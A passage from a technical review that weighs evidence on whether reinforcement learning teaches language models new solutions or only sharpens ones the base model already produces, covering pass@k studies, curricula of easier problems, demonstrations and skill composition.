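| Probability of the good answer | 5% on every prompt | nearly 100% on 90% of prompts, one in a million on the rest |
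| Average loss per answer | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Solved within 100 attempts | 99% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better on first attempts. But if each prompt had to be learned separately, reinforcement learning would barely improve it, because nearly every group of attempts would be all correct or all wrong. Model A would succeed at least once in about a third of its groups of eight attempts on every prompt, and could end up ahead.

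Longer responses make the problem worse because the loss on a response is a sum over its tokens. Small errors at every token add up, even when the model still produces the response often enough to be useful. In experiments on a graph puzzle, Chen and colleagues found that the model's KL divergence from the data grew in proportion to the length of the problem, while its coverage did not depend on length. During one training run, the KL divergence kept falling while coverage got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many.

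Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the best one. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their theory assumes that the model can match the data distribution and that the data contain good responses to the task. Coverage as they define it is usually impossible to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities of the data, so pass@k at a large k is the practical substitute.

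The assumption about the data matters for planning and recovery. If the training text rarely shows an agent repairing its own mistake, a model that predicts that text well will still be unlikely to make such repairs. This is a reason to add examples of recovery, but not a reason to add them early. In Chen and colleagues' theory, which covers pre-training and, with some caveats, SFT, demonstrations can improve coverage at either stage.

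### Learning from easier problems

In a real network, learning one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. Suppose a task requires every step to be right, and the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. It completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so training on that task alone would almost never give it a success to learn from. It completes a 5-step task 3% of the time, and 22% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If training on the short tasks raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, and the same skill carries over, the success rate on the 20-step task rises to 12% without the model ever having sampled a success on it.

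Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove something similar for a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind most language models. The network must apply a list of operations in order. It can already carry out each operation but has to learn which one comes next. When all the lists are longer than a critical length, the learning signal at the start of training is exponentially small. When the training set mixes lengths, the model learns the short lists first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady if the lengths rise gradually, but with large gaps between them, the reward stays flat for long periods and then jumps.

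*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reaches a compatible result for another simplified transformer, trained to follow a chain of connected points. If the training data includes enough simple examples, the model learns the task in a reasonable time and also solves complex examples it wasn't trained on. Without them, its behaviour stays essentially unchanged even after exponentially long training.

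Both proofs use very small networks, and Huang and colleagues supply the individual skills in advance. Prakash and Buvanesh tested the idea on an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to give the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a named end point. It solved none of these puzzles before training, and still solved none after training with each of four reinforcement learning algorithms. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve the large ones with an unmodified algorithm. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones.

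Some easy puzzles did not help. After training that included graphs with only two branches, the model often tried two branches and then stopped searching. After training that included graphs with five branches of only two nodes each, where it could look up the answer directly, the model showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. Shorter tasks will help a developer train recovery only if the model still has to recover in them.

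### Partial rewards, hints and demonstrations

Developers can also get a learning signal on a hard problem before any attempt fully succeeds, for example by rewarding individual steps. A survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguishes outcome-level rewards, which arrive only at the end of a response, from step-level rewards, which arrive after each reasoning step. In the date-parser task, an agent might earn partial reward for getting the parser's own tests to pass while billing is still broken. Attempts that got that far would then score higher than those that didn't, giving GRPO a difference to learn from.

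A partial reward still requires information about which steps help. Two of the algorithms that Prakash and Buvanesh tried estimate the value of a step by completing the solution from that point several times. When none of the completions succeeds, every step gets the same value, and the signal is zero again. When they used more capable models for the completions, roughly half of the steps got a signal, but the trained model still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repetition.

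A hint, such as the first few steps of a correct solution, raises the success rate on a problem directly. Demonstrations help more. In the one-choice example, imitating the right token raises its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, compared with p(1 − p) for a reward. At p = 0.001, a demonstration's effect is a thousand times as strong. It doesn't take many demonstrations to get reinforcement learning started. Cai and colleagues chose only 20 problems for teacher guidance in each of three rounds, and followed each round with standard GRPO. Their trained models solved many problems that the starting models had failed to solve.

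### How much of premise 1 stands

Premise 1 is true of the reward signal on a given problem at a given moment. If no attempt succeeds and the reward has no partial credit, GRPO learns nothing from that problem, and if successes are rare, it learns slowly. According to the theory, no algorithm can avoid this slow learning in the worst case, at least when it can check only complete responses and adjust only a final layer of weights.

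Premise 1 is wrong if it is read as a limit on what the trained network can do. A model can become able to solve a problem by practising on others, and none of the theorems rules this out for a full network trained on varied tasks. Reinforcement learning does need some success on tasks that exercise the same skill. A developer could therefore look for tasks short enough that the agent sometimes breaks a test, finds the cause and finishes the job. If there are none, the model needs help before reinforcement learning can begin. That help might come from mid-training, but premise 1 is no reason to prefer mid-training to a few demonstrations in SFT.

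## Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects existing solutions

In theory, training on some problems can enable a model to solve others that it never solved before. Several experiments since 2025 have tested whether reinforcement learning has this effect. They mostly found sharpening, meaning that solutions the model could already produce became more likely and few or no new ones appeared.

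### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared 7- to 32-billion-parameter base models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

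The paper also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it as training went on:

| | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
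| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the end of training, the model solved nearly three times as many Omni-MATH test problems on the first attempt as the base model did, but it solved fewer when each model had 256 attempts (pass@256). A limit set by the base model would explain why pass@256 didn't rise, but not why it fell. It fell partly because the model's answers became less varied. When the experimenters raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@256 improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

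On MATH500, however, all six of the paper's models, each trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, solved slightly more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts per problem. The largest gain was six problems out of 500, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve, but it is also hard to reconcile with a general narrowing of that range.

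The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a group of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. That starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the coding comparison does not strictly involve a base model.

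Base models may reach some correct answers by luck, and the hand-checking described earlier only partly answers this objection. One base-model answer that the paper prints as correct looks like recovery. On a problem about how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items, the model first gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible and starts again. Its second attempt ends in a false equation, and its third gives the correct answer, 73. But the third attempt adds one total up to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another to 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel out. The experimenters also picked the printed answers by hand from 2,048 samples. So the model can reject an impossible result and try again, but this answer is poor evidence that it can do so reliably.

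The paper contrasts reinforcement learning with distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen2.5 mathematics model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k tested, which was not true of a version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning.

The methods were not compared on equal terms, because the teacher was a stronger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning, and the amounts of data and compute were not matched. The result still counts against premise 2 of the argument for earlier training, that nothing else in post-training makes up for what is missing, because demonstrations in post-training supplied something that reinforcement learning hadn't. A developer whose model is already the strongest available has no such teacher, and would have to get demonstrations from people or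 from the model's own rare successes.

### Reinforcement learning on a known pre-training mixture

Outsiders don't know what data models such as Qwen2.5 were pre-trained on, so for *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pre-trained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They used mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked problems, whose formats (two kinds of Python code and ordinary prose) a program can tell apart. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

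Within one pass over the training problems, a model typically began writing nearly all its answers in a single format, and its accuracy rose most at the same time. This was usually the format in which it had been most accurate at the start. One small model started with 62% of its answers in the first code format and 28% in the second, then switched to the second, in which it was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the first format in pre-training. The new model started with a similar mix and was still more accurate in the second format, but during reinforcement learning it came to use the first, and its accuracy ended up lower.

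This means developers can't rely on reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour in the pre-training data. It can settle on a worse one, and how much of each behaviour the data contains can affect which one it settles on, even when the model's initial answers look much the same.

The models also improved in ways that a choice of format does not easily explain, though. After training on GSM8K alone, one of the larger models went from 33.4% to 43.6% on the harder MATH-500, and another, whose worked problems had all been in a single format, went from 4.8% to 9.6%. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.5 classify the errors that training had corrected, most were misread questions and faulty logic. These are gains in first-attempt accuracy, so they could still be sharpening. With 64 attempts, performance fell slightly on GSM8K in the main run and rose on AIME.

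### Problems that training seemed to fix

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

But the base model was already right on 23.5% of single attempts at these problems, and its pass@8 was 78%. The result therefore doesn't show what happens on problems that the base model almost never solves.

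Du and colleagues also examined the internal activity of a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that breaks the activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can name. They trained one autoencoder on activity from the starting model and every saved stage of the reinforcement learning run, to follow the same features over time. Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas.

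The scores are consistent with training mostly selecting solutions the model already had. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the features that training strengthened to the starting model's activity had about the same effect as the training. In another comparison, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8% without training, close to the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, worked examples gave only about a third of the gain from training.

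Longer training produced a larger gain. The first run had levelled off because its learning rate was falling towards zero. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the share of answers correct in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. Better formatting can't explain that gain, but sharpening still could, because they ran the 64-sample test only on the other model.

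In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, pass@1 had risen by 2.1 points, while pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma concluded that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand", and cancelled a longer run. But pass@64 fell by only one problem, from 20 to 19, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

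There are other reasons to give this run little weight. Qwen3-14B already had a long-reasoning mode, so it was not a base model. In that mode, the same trained checkpoint scored 0.222 on AIME, down from the original model's 0.458. Training had damaged the model, and the lost problem may be part of that damage. Verma says that 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate and that a different, longer recipe might expand what the model can do.

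### Replacing a small share of the tokens

Pass@k comparisons count solved problems but do not identify what the trained model does differently. To find out, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a trained model intervene in a base model's answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. The intervention works like this:

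1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far.
2. A program finds each model's most likely next token.
3. If the two tokens differ, the program writes the trained model's token. If they are the same, it samples the next token from the base model.
4. Both models read the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The two models disagreed at about 4% of positions.

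| What wrote the answers | pass@1 | Share of the gain from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, but with the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

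The 95% interval around the 90.5% runs from 77% to 109%, so the replacements may recover all of the gain or leave nearly a quarter of it unrecovered. The "Alright" result is notable because the base model writes everything after that word without help from the trained model. Zhang and colleagues cite other work that traces this opening to Qwen3's training data, which suggests that the base model had already learned a way of reasoning that usually begins with it. The trained model's other choices after the same opening added 5.2 points, the larger part of the gain.

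Replacing 4% of the tokens is a larger change than it sounds. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained around 250 replacements, and the base model continued from the changed text each time. The answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's usual ones. Most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, and they did not establish which replacements mattered. Verma found a similar concentration in the Qwen3-14B run, where a tenth of the tokens accounted for 70% of the change in the model's probabilities. The starting model had been unsure what to write at those tokens.

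The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write the word at fixed kinds of position, pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. They suggest that reinforcement learning may improve the model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, though they did not test this. That explanation would fit the definition of recovery used here, since pausing at the wrong moment only interrupts work that was going well.

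With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which agrees with the earlier pass@k results. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model but not clearly more than the base model. A trained model that solves no more problems than its base model may therefore still have learned useful choices, but its loss of variety hides their benefit. However, the mixture uses both models at every token, so this result does not show what either could do alone.

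### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only made a base model's likely solutions likelier, a different way of sampling might do the same job with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. They raise the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescale:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x)^α

Under power sampling with α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Lowering the temperature differs because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first leads to a single continuation with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three continuations with probability 0.2 each. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probability of each complete solution before adding them up. The first beginning gets a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and the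 second gets 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so power sampling is more likely to choose the first. Sampling at the matching temperature squares the total probability of each beginning, which gives 0.4² for the first and 0.6² for the second, so it is more likely to choose the second.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random position in it, rewrites everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely it is. With three modest-sized models, this nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and did better on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, while keeping more variety in its answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a much faster method that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, though AIME was not among the tests.

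Zhang and colleagues ran the original sampler on their own models. On MATH-500 it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 10.0% on the 2022 to 2024 problems, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, better than ordinary sampling but about the same as always choosing the most likely token. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the sampler.

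The sampler may be partly to blame. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Where You Struggle* that it uses most of its computation rewriting from positions where the model has little choice, and is slow to explore the few positions that matter. The sampler also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues tried restricting the rewriting to positions where the two models probably differed. This did not help, though a better sampler might.

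If the result holds up, it rules out one account of what reinforcement learning does, but it is still consistent with the wider view that reinforcement learning mostly selects existing solutions. Power sampling favours the responses that the base model is most likely to produce, while reinforcement learning favours those that a program has marked correct, including unlikely ones. On easy problems these are mostly the same responses, so power sampling works. On AIME, the base model is right about one time in ten and its most likely answers are usually wrong, so concentrating on them doesn't help. The base model may be able to produce the correct solutions, but picking them out takes information from outside the model.

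The earlier example of a task with five choices is consistent with this view. The base model sometimes makes each choice correctly but almost never gets all five right, and its most likely option may be wrong at every choice. A reward that favours the right options can change both, even if it shifts the probabilities at each choice only slightly. Whether this counts as selection or a new ability depends on which meaning of "can produce" we use.

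### Small models, short runs and mathematics

The models in these studies have between 150 million and 32 billion parameters, and size can change the result. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, small models mostly settled on code, while larger ones pre-trained on the same data often settled on prose, even when they had been more accurate in code at the start. Extrapolating from these models to ones many times larger would be risky.

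Most of the runs were also short. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* ran GRPO for at most 450 steps, though it also tested another group's coding model that had trained for 832. Verma's run lasted 200 steps. More steps reduced pass@256 in the 450-step run but improved first-attempt accuracy in Du and colleagues' experiment. So it isn't settled whether long runs help or hurt, and some longer or differently designed runs have produced models that solved problems their starting models did not.

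Tests on mathematics may understate how well reinforcement learning can produce new solutions. If a base model's pre-training data already included many worked solutions of the relevant kind, reinforcement learning has less to add. Zhao and colleagues note that Qwen's developers included synthetic mathematics and code in pre-training but have not disclosed the data. The only study with a known pre-training mixture used very small models.

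The experiments also have little in common with agent tasks. In nearly all of them, the model writes one answer and a program checks it, so the model never encounters a failed test or an unexpected file while it works. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives this lack of interaction as one possible reason training added so little. An agent that runs a test gets information it could not have gotten by sampling from the base model, and training could teach it to use that information in ways these experiments could not detect.

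## Evidence that post-training can go beyond what the base model produces

Premise 2 of the argument for earlier training is that nothing else in post-training makes up for behaviours the model never samples. Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from short runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which are a poor test of this premise. Other researchers have trained models to combine skills they already had, run reinforcement learning for longer or on harder problems, and added demonstrations.

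### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that change a string of characters. One removes repeated letters, for example, and another puts marks around each character. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did or remember them from pre-training. The training had two stages:

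1. The model saw each function's definition and worked out its output on example strings. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it learned to apply each function from its name alone.
2. The researchers split the functions into two sets. The model practised nested calls, such as func_2(func_16(x)), using functions from one set. The test used nested calls built from the other set, which the model had learned singly but never practised combining.

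For the second stage, they compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples the model's own answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Accuracy on the test was:

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
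| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%. On three-function problems, the other models mostly ignored or misread the nesting. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored it, and most of its errors came from misapplying a single function.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

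The trained model's lead over the starting model grew with more attempts on the harder problems. With five nested functions, it rose from 4 points on the first attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. With one or two functions, the lead shrank, as it did in the mathematics experiments. Yuan and colleagues suspect that those experiments showed no expansion because the base models could already solve most of the test problems. That explanation fits MATH500, where the base model solved 96% within 256 attempts. It fits Omni-MATH less well, because the base model left nearly a third of those problems unsolved and the model trained with reinforcement learning still did not solve them.

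The starting model in the string experiment could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. The result is therefore compatible with premise 1. But training on two-function problems also made five-function problems solvable, which is much harder to reconcile with the view that the starting model's successes on a problem limit what training can achieve on that problem.

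### When the skills are there but training still fails

Training each skill separately is usually not enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but failed most problems that needed two. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practising those skills alone may not prepare a model to combine them. It recommends training on complete multi-step tasks that a program can check. For the coding agent, that would mean practising whole repairs instead of drilling error messages and edits separately.

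Even reinforcement learning on combined tasks can fail to teach a model to combine its skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with scrambled number names, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five such problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on these chains when the fine-tuning data included chains of two, but brought no gains when the data contained only single problems, although the model had the separate skills.

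Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this as "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because the string model began with pairs, which it sometimes got right, while the arithmetic model began with longer chains and had no easier ones to learn from.

Qu tested how much the starting success rate matters. The task used two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G turns it into 78213. Each problem asked for two to four operations, including both F and G, and a program checked every step. Three small models first learned F and G separately, until they performed each one perfectly or nearly so. Some versions then trained on 100 or 300 examples of the operations combined. All of them finished with the same 150 updates of GRPO:

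| Model | Combined examples | First-attempt success, before → after | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |
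| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

Qwen3-1.7B had both skills but learned nothing from reinforcement learning without examples that combined them. Before reinforcement learning, it had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, so its success rate was probably below 0.03%. A hundred combined examples raised that rate at least about 200-fold, and reinforcement learning then multiplied it by seven.

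Gemma improved without any combined examples. Qu looked for a reason afterwards and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 20,000 attempts. The test missed this because it had only 150 problems, and at a rate of 6 in 2,000, a test that size would more often than not contain no solvable problem. Qu gives no matching count for the two Qwen models, so the explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, whether reinforcement learning works can depend on a very small number of successes, which a small test beforehand may not detect.

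Qu also trained versions that had learned only F. A hundred combined examples did not help any of them. With 300, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.5% to 39.9% after reinforcement learning. Knowing both operations therefore reduced the number of examples needed, but it was not essential. Qwen2.5-1.5B was one of the models that could use a skill inside complete solutions but not alone, so a developer who tested each skill separately would have thought the model lacked G.

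### Steps that pre-training never contained

Reinforcement learning sometimes leads a model to work in a different way. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The grammar has rules such as "b can become dff", which also work in reverse. The pre-training text consisted of chains of steps, each applying one rule. In post-training, the model had to reduce a long string to the single symbol it came from, using at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit.

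The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two highest difficulties in 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if ae shrinks to c and bc shrinks to a, the model can shrink bae directly to a. No such merged step appeared in the pre-training data, and by the end of training the model mostly reused merged steps it had found earlier.

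The token limit caused part of the difficulty, and with more tokens the pre-trained model might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time. But the shortcuts were valid and reusable. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model again found solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on one pattern that training had never required.

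In the grammar experiment, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so an attempt could contain an invalid step and still earn full marks. Rejection fine-tuning copies the whole successful attempt, including that step. GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose a group of G attempts has n successes, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all attempts that contain the step gives a total proportional to

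k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

which is the share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it. If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, the total is 0.50 − 0.83, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning makes it more likely. This may also help explain why imitation did so badly on the string functions.

### Longer runs and harder problems

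The merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 updates and became more common than single rules at about 12,500. A tiny model's updates are not comparable with a large one's, but there are signs that larger models also improve in some ways later than in others. In Du and colleagues' mathematics experiment, 86% of the strengthening of internal features, mostly related to formatting, happened in the first 50 steps, while gains in reasoning came more slowly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that their model had learned which of its known methods suited each problem after about 40 steps, but kept getting better at those methods long after that. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) relays the criticism that many studies stopped after a few hundred steps, too soon for new reasoning to appear.

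The best-known long run is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which NVIDIA researchers published in 2025. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, it argues that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains slowed, stopped or reversed after thousands of steps.

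*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports similar trouble. When the run continued with the same settings, scores on a set of coding problems suddenly dropped. In other cases, progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The fix was to make the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and restart the optimiser, the part of the software that turns gradients into weight changes.

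The earlier formula for the optimum shows why a new reference could matter. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the result becomes the new reference and training again reaches the optimum, the odds grow by the same factor once more, so after m rounds

odds after training = odds before training × e^(m/β)

At β = 0.2, a correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches 0.015% after one round, 2.2% after two and 99.8% after four. The penalty therefore limits the gain in each round but doesn't cap the total gain over several rounds, provided that training finds the correct answer in the first place.

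Extra training steps alone do not reliably help. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, pass@256 fell during the 450-step run. Drawing 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one at large k. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much worse. The paper leaves open whether a much larger run would do better.

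The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One model's fine-tuning examples had two to five steps and taught it only to work backwards. After fine-tuning, it solved 38.9% of the find-the-start problems with six to nine steps. More practice on short problems reduced this to 25.6%, while practice on long ones raised it to 96.0%.

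However, reinforcement learning did not teach this model a second method. On long problems that required working forwards, it scored 11.9% before training and 11.6% after. A model whose fine-tuning examples showed both methods reached 95.7% overall. *OMEGA* also found that accuracy mostly stayed near zero when a problem needed a new kind of strategy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found partial generalization on Countdown. Its models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

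Cai and colleagues chose the difficulty by measuring it. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem, picked a range of difficulty that still contained some problems it could solve, and ran GRPO on that range. The teacher solutions used before each GRPO run numbered between 20 and 43, although the description of the method gives 20. Averaged over five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points for ordinary reinforcement learning. Individual results varied widely:

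| Model and test | Pass@256 at the start | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After the three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models had been trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 but solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, compared with 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without that training. It may have run out of tokens or written answers that the checker could not read. If so, part of the gain in pass@256 could come from learning to finish an answer properly. This might also explain why ordinary reinforcement learning did so well on Qwen3-8B.

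There was also no run that used the chosen difficulty without the teacher, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Prakash and Buvanesh's graph puzzles are clearer evidence that the choice of problems can work by itself, because adding easier puzzles was enough to get reinforcement learning started.

### Adding demonstrations

Because SFT does not depend on the model's own attempts, *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) uses it to fill the gaps that reinforcement learning leaves. Its method, called ReLIFT, works like this:

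1. The model trains with reinforcement learning as usual, and the program notes the questions it finds hardest.
2. The program obtains worked solutions for those questions only.
3. It stores these solutions until there are enough for a training batch.
4. The model takes one fine-tuning step on the batch, then returns to reinforcement learning.

How often the fine-tuning steps occur depends on how training is going. Once the model sometimes answers a question correctly, reinforcement learning can take over.

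Post-training includes SFT and distillation, so even if reinforcement learning alone can only refine what the base model produces, post-training as a whole can do more. In Qu's experiment, SFT on 100 examples rescued Qwen3-1.7B. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that developers should put varied reasoning into pre-training and SFT data. But their model learned both its methods from 2,048 SFT examples, in one or two hours on at most four processors.

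Demonstrations work best when they show the complete behaviour. Training Qwen3-1.7B on separate demonstrations of F and G did not lead it to combine the two.

### Toy tasks and rare solutions

Defenders of the refinement view can object that most of these tasks are toy problems, and this is a serious objection to the results on combining skills. String functions and digit operations divide neatly into parts, a program can check them, and the experimenter can make them harder gradually. Repairing a billing system has none of these properties. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may not capture reasoning in which the skills are less distinct. On realistic problems, the evidence that reinforcement learning alone expands what a model can do is limited. It consists mainly of long training runs that eventually stopped improving and a few gains measured from doubtful starting scores.

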